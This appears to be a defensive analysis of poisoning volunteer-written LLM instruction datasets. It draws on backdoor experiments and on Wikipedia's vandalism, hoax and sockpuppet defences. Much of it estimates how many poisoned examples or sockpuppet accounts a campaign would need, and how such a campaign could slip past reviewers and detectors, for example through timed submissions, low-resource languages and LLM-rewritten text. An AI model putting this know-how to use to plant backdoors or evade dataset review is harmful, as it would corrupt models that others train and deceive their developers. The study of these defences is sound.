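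Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a small language model that labels each résumé with skills. When a group could change both the text and the label, it reliably controlled the model's output by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 résumés used for training. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the label it wanted, or between 1 and 5 percent of the whole training set. Even then, it couldn't reliably make that label the model's top prediction.

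OpenAssistant's volunteers could write both a question and its answer, which resembles the easier case. People who share chats on ShareGPT write only the user's side, so a group poisoning that data may need many more examples, though no one has measured this on chat data.

### Real people don't need false accounts

The formula doesn't depend on who the group's members are. A hundred friends who each contribute one example have the same α as one person who contributes a hundred examples through sockpuppets, but an identity check would stop only the sockpuppets.

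The friends might still do worse, because people make mistakes. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members of the group getting the instructions slightly wrong. In some cases, enough mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100 percent to under 60 percent. A group with 0.25 percent of the data and mistakes by 10 percent of its members did better than a group twice its size with mistakes by 40 percent. One person with many accounts should find it easier to be consistent.

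Larger groups can supply more examples, and they can also better predict what will work. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, show that members can pool their data to make these predictions in advance. The accuracy depends on the number of members, not their share of the platform. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, because the same percentage of users is a bigger group. Several groups may also act at once, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to groups whose goals partly agree.

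### From examples to volunteers

The figure of 100 examples in the marmalade calculation is only an illustration, but it is close to several of the measured counts.

| Study | What the attacker controlled | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Written examples | 50 to 90, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 | Success rate for the switch to German passed 80 percent |
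| Souly and colleagues, one Llama model | Written examples | 100 of 1,000 | Complied with 96 percent of triggered harmful requests |
| Hardt and colleagues | Text and labels of résumés | Fewer than 125 of 25,000 | Reliable control of the chosen label |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 200 of 2,000 | Chose a false statement 51 to 65 percent of the time, up from 5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Text of preferred answers | About 4,800 of 160,800 | Mentions rose by between 1 and 82 points, depending on the model |

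OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages, or about 12 each. At that rate, nine volunteers could write 100 replies if they wrote nothing else. It would take about 20 volunteers if they wrote the usual mixture of questions and replies. Aya's 2,997 registered users produced 204,114 pairs, or about 68 each, so two average contributors could produce 100.

These averages make the task look harder than it would be for a determined attacker. One person could write 100 examples in a few evenings, and some honest volunteers wrote far more. The attacker might still want to use several accounts, or get friends to help, so that no single account submitted a suspicious number of limericks.

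The group would also have to allow for losses between submission and training. If OpenAssistant's reviewers rejected half of its replies, it would have to write 200 to get 100 into the dataset. Aya would have published nearly all 200. Developers may then train on only part of a dataset, which reduces the number of poisoned examples. A developer who picked a random tenth of OpenAssistant's messages would be left with about ten of the 100 limericks, fewer than any of these experiments needed. Merging the whole dataset with a million clean examples from elsewhere would leave all 100 in place.

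## Which lessons from fighting wiki vandalism carry over?

The better a project checks submissions, the fewer of a group's poisoned examples survive until training. Wikipedia's volunteers have checked strangers' work since 2001, so they have had far more practice than any dataset project. But they mostly remove bad edits after publication, and they rely on quick action and many readers. A dataset project has to find bad examples before other people download them, so some of Wikipedia's methods transfer much better than others.

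### From edit filters to page protection

If a vandal replaces the opening of Wikipedia's marmalade article with an insult, the first obstacle is the edit filter, a set of simple rules, many of which look for words common in vandalism. These filters can block an edit, warn the person making it or tag it for someone to examine (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*).

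In most language editions, an edit that passes the filters appears on the site immediately. On English Wikipedia, it is then checked by ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers created in 2010 and that was trained on examples of past vandalism. When the bot classifies an edit as vandalism, it restores the previous version of the page, which Wikipedians call reverting, and warns the editor. By one estimate from about 2015, bots removed half of all vandalism.

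Other programs score edits but leave the decision to people. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, developed one called ORES. Patrollers, the volunteers who look through recent changes and new articles, can use its scores to check the most suspicious edits first. Any registered user can also put articles on a watchlist and see when someone changes them, so someone who knows the subject well may notice a subtle error that a patroller would miss. Casual readers catch some of the remaining vandalism.

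If vandals keep returning to an article, administrators can protect it. On English Wikipedia, the mildest level of protection limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits. Administrators can also block the vandal's account, and a few trusted volunteers can use a tool called CheckUser to look for the same person's other accounts. These defenses depend on honest administrators, and they failed on Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group of administrators took control.

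### How fast and accurate the checks are

ClueBot NG, a Wikipedia anti-vandalism bot, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns to find out what the bot contributed. Without it, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, so readers saw more vandalism. Editors and other tools reverted a smaller share of these edits at first, but eventually removed the rest.

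The best accuracy figures come from Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*. They compared ORES with a successor they had built, using edits from one week in July 2022. Editors had reverted 7 percent of the roughly one million edits in the full test set. Given one reverted edit and one that had stayed, ORES rated the reverted one more suspicious 84 percent of the time, and the new model 88 percent.

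Both models raise many false alarms. When the researchers set them to catch 75 percent of the reverted edits, only 22 percent of the edits that ORES flagged had actually been reverted, compared with 28 percent for the new model. Suppose that 700 of 10,000 edits should be reverted. Patrollers using the new model could find 525 of them by reading about 1,875 edits. Without scores, they would have to read about 7,500. But a project that deleted everything the new model flagged would lose 1,350 good edits. The new model typically took one second to score an edit.

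Much of the models' accuracy comes from information about the editor. Whether the editor had an account influenced the new model more than any other feature. Editors reverted anonymous edits about 8 times as often as those by registered users, but ORES flagged them 20 times as often. The new model flagged them 9.5 times as often, and a version with no information about the editor flagged them about 3 times as often. That version still matched ORES at ranking edits, with slightly lower precision.

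A dataset project could use similar scores to decide which submissions to review first. But the models that produce these scores are trained on past reverts, so they detect the kinds of edits that earlier patrollers caught. If reviewers have always approved a certain kind of harmless-looking submission, a model trained on their decisions will approve it too.

*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) applies the same approach to Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that stores facts as linked records instead of prose. It fine-tunes a language model to predict which changes to these records editors will revert. The model was pretrained on about 100 languages, but Wikidata includes more than 300, so it may do worse in the others. Filters for community datasets could have the same problem in small languages, where human reviewers are also scarce. The paper also warns that attackers could use its published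 code and data to design edits that avoid detection. An open dataset project would have to decide whether to publish its own filters.

### The hoaxes that lasted

Hoax articles are a better comparison for poisoned examples than insults, which are much easier to spot, because people who write hoaxes usually want readers to believe them. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles that English Wikipedia's volunteers had patrolled, flagged and eventually deleted.

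Patrollers looked at 80 percent of all new articles within an hour and 95 percent within a day. Volunteers flagged 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of the patroller's visit and 92 percent within a day, but only 96 percent within a month. One hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another month.

These figures are probably too favourable, because they exclude hoaxes that nobody has found. They also exclude false statements in otherwise accurate articles, which Wikipedia cannot tag individually. A poisoned example in a mostly sound dataset is more like one of these statements than an entirely invented article.

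Kumar and colleagues then compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and attracted at least five views a day, with hoaxes that patrollers had caught and with legitimate articles created on the same days. The successful hoaxes had a median of 134 words, nearly twice as many as the legitimate articles. The successful hoaxes also looked more like ordinary Wikipedia articles than the failed ones did. On average, 92 percent of a failed hoax was plain text, with few links, tables or references, compared with 71 percent of a successful hoax and 58 percent of a legitimate article.

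Some differences between hoaxes and legitimate articles were visible only outside the article. The pages a hoax linked to tended to link to each other less than the pages a legitimate article linked to. Other articles had mentioned the subjects of 60 percent of legitimate articles before those articles existed, compared with 40 percent for successful hoaxes. For 24 percent of successful hoaxes, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the article did, compared with under 5 percent for legitimate articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the hoaxers often planted these mentions themselves. A quarter of successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, but only 3 percent of legitimate articles did.

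These outside clues mattered more than the article's appearance. In an experiment, the researchers paired 64 hoaxes with real articles that looked similar and asked people to pick the hoax without searching the web. Participants were right 66 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and tended to trust longer articles with more links. A program that used all the clues was right 86 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 47 percent when the researchers limited it to the article's appearance.

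OpenAssistant's reviewers judged messages one at a time, so they were in much the same position as the people in this experiment. A dataset project can't copy the program's clues directly, because training examples don't link to each other as articles do. But when a reviewer is judging one marmalade answer, the project could also show them the other thirty-nine and its author's earlier work.

### What review before publication costs

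Some Wikipedias adopted Flagged Revisions (FlaggedRevs), which holds back edits by newcomers and people without accounts. Readers see the last approved version of a page until a trusted volunteer approves the new edit. Experienced editors' changes appear immediately. German Wikipedia automatically exempts editors from this review after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

The system did what its designers wanted. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) examined 17 language editions for a year before and a year after each adopted it. They counted edits that were visible to the public before somebody reverted them. For people without accounts, the number fell by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large drop compared with the usual month-to-month variation. It fell by nearly as much for people making their first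 edit with an account. It did not change by a statistically significant amount for returning registered editors, most of whose work didn't need approval.

Critics had expected the review system to drive people away. Tran and colleagues' 2022 study found some evidence that people without accounts contributed less, but the overall effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most. The system didn't noticeably teach people to submit better edits, so reviewers still had to reject the bad ones. Reviewers also faced a sudden backlog when an edition switched the system on, because they often had to check past edits by untrusted users.

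FlaggedRevs nevertheless lost support. German Wikipedians had voted 905 to 362 to keep it after a year's trial, and 25 language editions eventually adopted it. But in 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing it on more wikis because of technical problems and the cost of staff to configure and maintain it. In the later study, which draws on archived discussions and seven interviews, Tran and colleagues conclude that a system can perform well on quantitative measures and still conflict with a community's norms and how it rewards its members. A dataset project that wants to review everything should therefore plan for the reviewers' time and find out whether they want the job.

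A simpler measure is to require an account. Hundreds of thousands of wikis exist besides Wikipedia, and the company Wikia, now called Fandom, hosts many about games, television and other interests. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020), researchers studied 136 of them that had suddenly stopped accepting edits from people without accounts. They compared activity in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for the trend on each wiki. For a typical wiki, they estimated these changes at the moment the rule took effect:

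| Weekly activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that someone later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Words added, weighted by how long they lasted | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The rule stopped most bad edits and a third of good ones. Because good edits were much more common, the typical wiki lost 208 good edits a week to avoid 34 bad ones. This balance would change on a wiki under heavy attack. Effects also varied, and unreverted edits increased on 50 of the 136 wikis. The wikis had no comparison group. Their administrators had also requested or accepted the change, so other communities might respond differently.

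Even people who already had accounts made over a third fewer unreverted edits after the change. Hill and Shaw think that strangers' edits, including clumsy ones, prompt regular contributors to improve a page. Strangers can also become valuable contributors. *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (Champion and Hill, 2025) found that people who keep editing Wikipedia without an account tend to move towards articles that many people read but that need improvement.

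OpenAssistant and Aya both required accounts, so they had already accepted losing some contributors. A stricter requirement, such as proof of identity, would presumably put off more people. The median language in Aya had 15 contributors, so losing a third of them would leave ten to write and check everything.

Requiring accounts mainly stops people who can't be bothered to register. Wikipedia has allowed only logged-in users to create articles since January 2006, so registered users created every hoax that Kumar and colleagues studied. Someone willing to write 100 poisoned examples would probably be willing to register too.

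Rejecting people's work can also drive away good volunteers. Halfaker et al. found that the strict quality control Wikipedia's community adopted in response to rapid growth, and the programs it used to reject edits, were key reasons why fewer newcomers stayed. A filter that wrongly rejects a new volunteer's first reply could therefore deprive a dataset project of many later contributions and a potential reviewer.

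### When submissions are cheap to produce

Language models have made it much easier to produce text that looks like a serious contribution. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues that successful volunteer projects all need some way to assess contributions, and that AI "slop spam" undermines the communities that do this work. Williams is writing about shared knowledge in general and does not measure how much reviewers' workloads have grown.

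In a project with OpenAssistant's rules, if one person submits 1,000 machine-written replies, volunteers must complete 3,000 reviews. At one minute each, the reviews would take 50 hours, while a language model could write the replies in an afternoon. Tired reviewers might skim, which would help a group get its examples accepted, or they might stop reviewing. Honest contributions would also wait longer for review.

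English Wikipedia's editors responded to this imbalance in August 2025 by letting administrators delete machine-written pages without the usual discussion if there are clear signs that nobody checked the text. These signs include remarks the chatbot addressed to its user and references to books or papers that don't exist. The rule saves reviewers from long discussions about pages that took their authors almost no effort.

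A dataset project could adopt a similar rule for obvious cases, as OpenAssistant did when it searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT. But this would mostly catch careless people, since a group that wanted its examples to stay would check them first. The marmalade limericks, whether a person or a program wrote them, contain no invented references for a reviewer to find.

### Fewer readers and no simple undo

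Anyone who reads a vandalized wiki page can see the damage. The damage from a poisoned example appears only after a developer trains a model on it, so the example itself may look harmless. This is a problem for every method that relies on the text looking objectionable, including word filters, reader reports and programs trained on past reverts.

Most examples in a large dataset will probably have few readers. Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted at least a week also had few, with a median of three views a day. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be caught sooner, but the relationship was weak, and 24 of them got more than 10,000 views before anyone flagged them. If thousands of readers can miss an invented person or event, readers would be even less reliable at catching poisoned examples that contain nothing false.

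Checking a random sample after release also has limits. In the earlier example, 100 of OpenAssistant's 69,614 assistant messages were marmalade limericks. A developer who read 500 of the messages at random would have about an even chance of seeing at least one limerick, and about a one in six chance of seeing at least two, which might suggest a pattern. But a developer who wasn't looking for that pattern might well assume a volunteer had written them as a joke.

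Damage is also much harder to undo in a dataset than on a wiki. Anyone who finds an insult on Wikipedia can restore the previous version in seconds. When a dataset's maintainers delete a poisoned example, they fix only the next release. The old release remains on other people's computers and in any larger collection that includes it, and it still affects the behaviour of models already trained on it. The maintainers may not know who downloaded it.

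Wikipedia has a milder form of this problem because other websites copy its text. In 2005, someone edited the article on the American journalist John Seigenthaler to falsely link him to the Kennedy assassinations. After Wikipedia corrected the article about four months later, the claim remained for another three weeks on sites that had copied it. Those sites could replace the article with a newer copy, but a developer who had trained a model on poisoned data would have to train it again or try to train the backdoor out of it.

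Catching bad contributions quickly matters much less for dataset projects than for Wikipedia. Vandalism on Wikipedia starts to mislead readers as soon as it appears, so ClueBot NG's ability to act within seconds is a great strength. A poisoned training example does nothing until somebody trains on it, so a slow, thorough check that finishes before a release works just as well as an instant one.

Review before publication should suit datasets better than it suited Wikipedia. A common objection on wikis is that people enjoy seeing their work appear straight away. Dataset volunteers already expect to wait for a release, so a further delay might bother them less, although none of these studies tested this. OpenAssistant's volunteers accepted a system that required others to approve their replies. Finding enough reviewers who can recognise a problem would still be difficult.

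### When a snapshot catches an edit before the revert

AI developers get Wikipedia's text partly from snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a snapshot can include a malicious edit even if a patroller reverts it minutes later. They found that the timing of the snapshots was predictable. Using Wikipedia's records, without attacking the live site, they conservatively estimated that an attacker could have got edits to 6.5 percent of its articles into a snapshot.

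The closest link between wiki vandalism and poisoned training data is that a snapshot can preserve a bad edit after the site has reverted it, which makes delays in reverting much more serious. Geiger and Halfaker found that when ClueBot NG was down, the other defences eventually caught up, but a snapshot taken in the meantime would have preserved the vandalism those defences hadn't yet reached. Even an edit that lasts only ten minutes on the site can influence every model that developers later train on a snapshot taken during that time.

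Carlini and colleagues suggested making the timing less predictable, or waiting between copying the text and publishing it so that the published copy can include later reverts. Waiting would also work for community datasets, which are similarly vulnerable just before a release. A group might submit its examples close to the deadline, when reviewers have little time left. In OpenAssistant, a late message would often have belonged to an unfinished conversation tree and stayed out of the main training file. Aya's original pairs needed no approval, so one written on the last day could have entered the dataset without another volunteer reading it.

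A project could close submissions a few weeks before each release and use the time for review. The hoax figures suggest that waiting might help only a little. Volunteers had flagged 92 percent of the hoaxes after one day and 96 percent a month later. Even that small gain came from a site where readers and patrollers could come across a hoax at any time. Submissions waiting for a dataset release have no such audience, so a delay would help only if the project assigned people to examine them.

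## Can sockpuppet detection link the accounts behind a campaign?

Sockpuppet detection works best when somebody already suspects one account. It can then point to others that probably share an owner, but it is much less reliable for searching a whole project for accounts nobody suspects. This would still help a dataset project. If OpenAssistant's moderators had caught one account sending in marmalade limericks and linked it to nine more, they could have removed the whole campaign.

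### How Wikipedia investigates

Wikipedia expects most people to use one account, but its software doesn't stop them from opening more. The site permits some extra accounts, such as those of editors who could face persecution for writing about politics or religion. It forbids using extra accounts to deceive, for example by voting twice in a discussion or returning after a ban.

An investigation starts when an editor names the suspected accounts and presents evidence. Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases* requires evidence clearly showing that the accounts seem likely to have the same operator and to be breaking the rules. According to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013), accusers typically point to accounts that edit the same articles, appeared at about the same time, vandalise pages in the same way or vote together.

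An administrator compares the accounts' behaviour and may decide the case on that alone. If doubt remains, the administrator can ask for help from a CheckUser, one of the few volunteers with access to technical logs. These logs include the IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) each account edited from. If the investigation confirms the accusation, the administrator blocks the sockpuppet indefinitely and decides separately what to do about the main account.

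CheckUsers don't search the logs on a hunch. The *Requests for checkuser* page on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for images and other media, calls a check "a last resort for difficult cases". An IP address can reveal roughly where somebody lives or who employs them, so Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page forbids people to post logs and other private evidence in public. The software records every check, and a commission can audit how CheckUsers use their access. These precautions matter because a dishonest CheckUser can do serious damage. A CheckUser allied with the administrators who took over Croatian Wikipedia fabricated results to try to clear one of them.

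Until recently, Wikipedia publicly showed the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. The Wikimedia Foundation has replaced these public addresses with temporary accounts, which reached English Wikipedia in November 2025. Each account has a generated name, and only editors with special permission can see the address behind it. This gives casual editors more privacy, but fewer people can notice that a string of edits came from one place. Wikipedia also deletes its technical logs after about 90 days, so CheckUsers usually can't compare a new account's connection with that of an account that stopped editing a year ago.

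### Orangemoody and its 381 accounts

In 2015, volunteers on English Wikipedia began investigating a suspicious account called Orangemoody. After two months, they had linked it to a network that was taking money from small businesses and minor celebrities. Administrators blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles in what was then the largest scandal of its kind on Wikipedia.

*Wikipedia rocked by 'rogue editors' blackmail scam targeting small businesses and celebrities* (Merrill and Owen, 2015) includes interviews with several of the victims. Dan Thompson, a holiday company manager, had tried to publish an article about his firm. A few days later, someone told him that Wikipedia had declined it, and offered to rewrite it and use "my privileges" to publish it. The new version appeared, Thompson paid $400, and the article then disappeared. The scammers demanded monthly payments from other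 victims to "protect" their pages. In some cases, the scammers may themselves have got the original articles rejected.

Once a customer had paid, a second account reviewed the article and moved it into the encyclopedia. The reviewer looked independent but belonged to the same network. A group could do something similar on a dataset platform, where one account's reply needs approval from others.

The investigators started with one account and traced the others from it with help from CheckUsers. They didn't need to know who ran the accounts. When Merrill and Owen published their article, nobody had established the scammers' names or even whether there was more than one scammer. A dataset project could also remove a campaign without identifying anyone behind it, provided it knew which accounts to remove.

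But Orangemoody left evidence that a poisoning campaign wouldn't. It had customers, who could describe the messages they received and the payments they made. Its articles also had to be visible and flattering, and many read like advertisements. People who poison a dataset don't have to contact anyone, and their examples can look ordinary.

### A campaign that lasted ten years

A more recent case involved someone who took more trouble to hide. By August 2025, a little-known artist had articles in 335 language editions of Wikipedia, more than any country had. Grnrchst (2025), in *The article in the most languages*, went through all of them and found that existing editors had independently created only six. The rest came from a network of up to 200 accounts and even more IP addresses, many of them proxies, which hide where a connection comes from.

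One account wrote at least 92 of the articles about the artist between August 2017 and early March 2019, and people editing from IP addresses around the world added more. Five days after that account's last article, another editor messaged it to ask about the articles, and new ones from IP addresses almost stopped. From December 2021, the network created 183 more articles, using a new account for each. Each account put a single image on its user page, made dozens of minor edits to unrelated articles, created its article about the artist, made about a dozen more minor edits and then stopped editing.

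An administrator who checked any one of these accounts would have seen a newcomer with a short, harmless record. Grnrchst found the pattern by comparing the accounts. The older ones shared the same interests and wrote the same kinds of edit summaries, the short notes in which editors explain their changes. A formal sockpuppet investigation later confirmed the connections.

The same routine would work on a dataset that accepted an example from each new account. If 183 accounts each contributed one poisoned example, they would supply about twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. A moderator who found one of these examples would find no others from the same account. The Wikipedia campaign also moved into editions with few active users, and a poisoner might similarly choose a language with few reviewers.

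The network's success finally drew attention to it, because people wondered why an obscure artist had more articles than the United States. Other investigations have also depended on luck. *Paid editing with political connections* (Smallbones, 2020) describes a public relations operation with twelve sockpuppets that Wikipedia would probably have missed if the operation hadn't made two small editing mistakes. Networks that made no mistakes don't appear in the records, so studies based on confirmed cases probably make detection look easier than it is.

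### Clues in style, behaviour and connections

People who write under several names often keep the same writing habits. Solorio and colleagues describe two linked accounts, Inanna and Altau, that both left out the space after a full stop. A program can measure hundreds of such habits, including punctuation, sentence length and favourite words, and calculate how much the writing of two accounts differs.

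The researchers tested this on 623 pairs of accounts. Wikipedia had confirmed 305 of them as sockpuppets and cleared 105, and the researchers added 213 pairs of editors who had taken part in the same discussions without being accused. Their program's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 73 percent. This was a useful early result, following a trial on only 77 cases, but about half the pairs were sockpuppets, a far higher proportion than a moderator would face when looking through a whole community.

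Behaviour can reveal that accounts share an owner even when their writing doesn't. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied 2.9 million accounts that commented on nine websites, including CNN and Breitbart. They had no confirmed list of sockpuppets, so they inferred which accounts shared an owner from when and where they posted. They first removed the busiest IP addresses, which might belong to a whole office or country. They then counted two accounts as having the same owner if both had posted from one IP address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other, at least three times. They labelled 3,656 accounts as sockpuppets this way.

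Linked accounts voted on each other's posts an average of 9.35 times, compared with 0.40 for random pairs of ordinary users, and nearly all of these votes were favourable. They also wrote more like each other than like other people. Their owners seemed to disguise public details more carefully than private ones. Linked accounts' private email addresses were 50 percent more similar than those of ordinary users, but their public display names were only 25 percent more similar.

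Kumar and colleagues then trained a program to recognise sockpuppets. Given one sockpuppet and one ordinary account, it ranked the sockpuppet as more suspicious 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it was given a known sockpuppet and had to find its partner, the figure rose to 91 percent. Using only information about activity, such as how often two accounts joined the same discussions, it still reached 86 percent.

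The 91 percent needs some caution because the researchers picked out their sockpuppets partly by whether they posted together, then let the program use how often accounts did so as a clue. Someone who used a different connection for each account would have counted as several ordinary users, so the result doesn't measure how well the program would find people who hide their connections. It does support Wikipedia's practice of starting with a suspect, since finding an account's partner was much easier than recognising a sockpuppet by itself.

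Accounts can behave alike without sharing an owner or having bad intent. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) grouped the edits of 1,988 people who had worked on 49 articles connected with Ukraine. The method produced 176 clusters and was good at grouping accounts that made similar edits. But most clusters reflected a single page or topic, and the method didn't reliably separate legitimate editors from the rest. On a dataset, it might group legitimate contributors with attackers because they write about the same topic.

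### A detector trained on 12,194 investigations

The most thorough recent test is *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (Raszewski and De Kock, 2025). They collected 23,610 investigations from English Wikipedia and edits other people made to the same articles in the same period. Their program used only the article title and edit summary. These summaries average 45 characters and may contain only a phrase like "fixed errors".

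Earlier programs had mostly learned how sockpuppets write in general. Raszewski and De Kock wanted theirs to learn one person's habits from a few examples, so they used meta-learning, which prepares a program to learn new tasks quickly. They trained a copy of the program on one investigation, moved the original's settings part of the way towards the copy's, and repeated this with the next investigation. After 12,194 investigations, the original was a good starting point for learning any new person's habits.

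They tested it on 1,355 other investigations. In each, they treated the sockpuppet with the most edits as the accused account and trained the program on its edits and some by uninvolved editors. The program then had to pick out edits by the rest of the group. This test was more realistic than those in previous studies, which had trained on edits from several of a group's accounts. Those edits would reveal in advance how the owner varied their style, which investigators don't know when they start with one suspect.

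The program ranked a sockpuppet's edit as more suspicious than another editor's 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent without meta-learning. At the setting the researchers chose for flagging edits, its precision was 69 percent and its recall 71 percent. Meta-learning raised precision by about ten percentage points and barely changed recall, so its main benefit was fewer false accusations. The program performed just as well in investigations with only 10 to 19 sockpuppet edits.

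The program did poorly on groups that left their edit summaries blank or wrote common ones, such as the name of the section they had edited. About a quarter of all edits had no summary. Raszewski and De Kock suggest also giving the program the text that an editor changed.

Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the program can't replace investigations by people. Someone could lose an account they had used for years because of a wrong verdict. The program could also expose an honest editor's second account, including one that protected them from persecution. The researchers propose using its output as additional evidence in an open investigation, or to suggest accounts for a person to investigate.

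### What happens when sockpuppets are rare

The test that measured 69 percent precision used a set of edits in which 34.4 percent came from sockpuppets. Where sockpuppets are rarer, a smaller share of accusations would be right.

In a sample of 10,000 edits with the same proportions as the test, sockpuppets would have made 3,440. The program catches 71 percent of these, or about 2,436. If these are 69 percent of everything it flags, it flags about 3,508 edits in total, and the other 1,072 are false alarms. Other editors made the remaining 6,560 edits, so the program wrongly flags about 16 percent of their work.

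If only 1 percent of edits came from sockpuppets, they would make 100 of every 10,000 edits, and the program would catch 71 of those. It would also flag about 16 percent of the other 9,900, or about 1,619. Only 71 of the 1,690 flagged edits would come from sockpuppets, so precision would drop to about 4 percent.

| Share of edits by sockpuppets | Correctly flagged, per 10,000 edits | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
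|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4 percent (as in the test) | 2,436 | 1,072 | 69 percent |
| 10 percent | 708 | 1,471 | 32 percent |
| 1 percent | 71 | 1,619 | 4 percent |

These figures are approximate because Raszewski and De Kock averaged their results over many investigations of different sizes, so the averages don't fit together exactly. If we calculate from their overall accuracy instead, the false alarm rate is 19 percent and the precision in the last row is just under 4 percent.

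The same arithmetic explains why Wikipedia waits for an accusation. In Solorio and colleagues' collection, administrators had confirmed about three quarters of the accusations they ruled on. If sockpuppets made three quarters of the edits and the error rates stayed the same, more than 90 percent of the program's flags would be correct. In practice, it would do somewhat worse, because wrongly accused editors presumably resemble the suspect more than random editors do.

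A project would also judge an account on all of its work, which should reduce the errors. Flags on 28 of an account's 40 contributions would be much stronger evidence than a single flag. But the errors aren't independent, because the program could repeatedly flag an honest volunteer who happens to write like the suspect.

An open search is harder still because there are so many possible pairs. OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers form about 91 million pairs, and ten sockpuppets with one owner account for 45 of them. A program that wrongly linked one pair in a thousand would produce about 91,000 false links. If a moderator already suspected one of the ten accounts, the program would need only 13,499 comparisons and would produce 13 or 14 false links and at most nine correct ones, few enough for a person to check in an afternoon.

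### What would change on a dataset

No one seems to have measured sockpuppet detection on a community dataset, so its performance there has to be inferred. Longer text should help, since an assistant's reply often fills a paragraph or more and gives a program much more text to analyze than a 45-character summary does.

But the amount of text per account matters too. The editors in Solorio and colleagues' study had each written about 83 comments averaging 529 characters, or some 44,000 characters per person. If a group spread 100 poisoned replies over 20 accounts, each account would have only five. The group might also post innocent messages to build up each account's record, which would give investigators more text to compare.

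Replies written in the assistant's role may also reveal less about their writers than discussions do. Solorio and colleagues took their text from the pages where editors argue rather than from articles, because an encyclopedia's format leaves less room for personal style. A volunteer writing as a helpful assistant also follows a format. Messages written in the user's role should contain more of the writer's own habits.

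Language is another obstacle. Solorio and colleagues worked only with English Wikipedia, as did Raszewski and De Kock, while Aya's pairs cover 65 languages. A missing space after a full stop might identify someone in both English and Spanish, but their favourite words won't. In the smallest languages, a program would have few other writers to learn from. But Aya's median language has 15 contributors, so a moderator would have only 105 pairs of contributors to compare and might not need a program.

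Behavioural clues should work much better against dishonest voting than against dishonest writing. Accounts that want to approve or remove the same messages all have to vote on or flag those messages. OpenAssistant deleted a reply after five red flags, so if the same five accounts had flagged thirty replies, its operators could have seen this in their records. Accounts that only write poisoned examples have no reason to interact. Each can answer a different marmalade question in a different conversation without replying to or voting for the others, which removes the interactions that Kumar and colleagues found so informative.

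Shared internet connections would cause false alarms in some of the most valuable parts of a project. Volunteers at one of Aya's group sessions, or students at one university, may appear to share an IP address. Kumar and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring the busiest addresses. In a small language where one university supplies most of the contributors, this would mean ignoring most of the evidence.

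A dataset project also has a different timetable from Wikipedia's. If it deleted its connection logs after 90 days and released the dataset after a year, the records for most contributions would be gone before the final review. Keeping the logs longer would put more volunteers' private information at risk. Checking new accounts every month would partly avoid this tradeoff, but it would catch only links that already looked suspicious at the time.

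None of these clues would link a recruited group in the same way, because its members have different habits and connections. They might still arrive together or concentrate on the same subject.

### When a language model does the writing

People could disguise their writing style long before chatbots. Solorio and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked volunteers to write 500 words while hiding their usual style, then to imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Both disguises made programs worse at identifying the writers. But keeping up a disguise over hundreds of messages takes effort, and Kumar and colleagues found that most sockpuppet owners still wrote similarly across their accounts.

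A language model can remove most of that effort by rewriting every message in a different voice. Raszewski and De Kock expect sockpuppet owners to use models this way or to automate their contributions completely, and they list rewritten text as a remaining challenge for their program. Their accuracy figures therefore may not hold for a group that uses a language model. The results from 2013 and 2017 are even weaker evidence about such a group, because no comparable tools existed when people wrote those comments.

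Unrelated accounts can look alike when honest contributors use the same chatbot. Suppose 300 of a project's volunteers use one to tidy their grammar, perhaps because they are writing in a second language. That creates nearly 45,000 pairs of accounts with similar phrasing but different owners. A detector trained to match writing styles might link many of these pairs and miss a poisoner whose accounts all sound different. A ban on pasted chatbot text, like OpenAssistant's, is harder to enforce when a volunteer wrote the answer and a model only polished it.

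If a campaign submits limericks about marmalade, rewording them doesn't remove the pattern they share. A moderator who noticed that forty answers about marmalade rhymed could list the accounts that wrote them, then compare when those accounts joined, what else they wrote and how they voted. The operators could then check the technical logs of only those accounts, perhaps a dozen. Grnrchst's investigation also started with a strange set of articles and moved to the accounts behind them.

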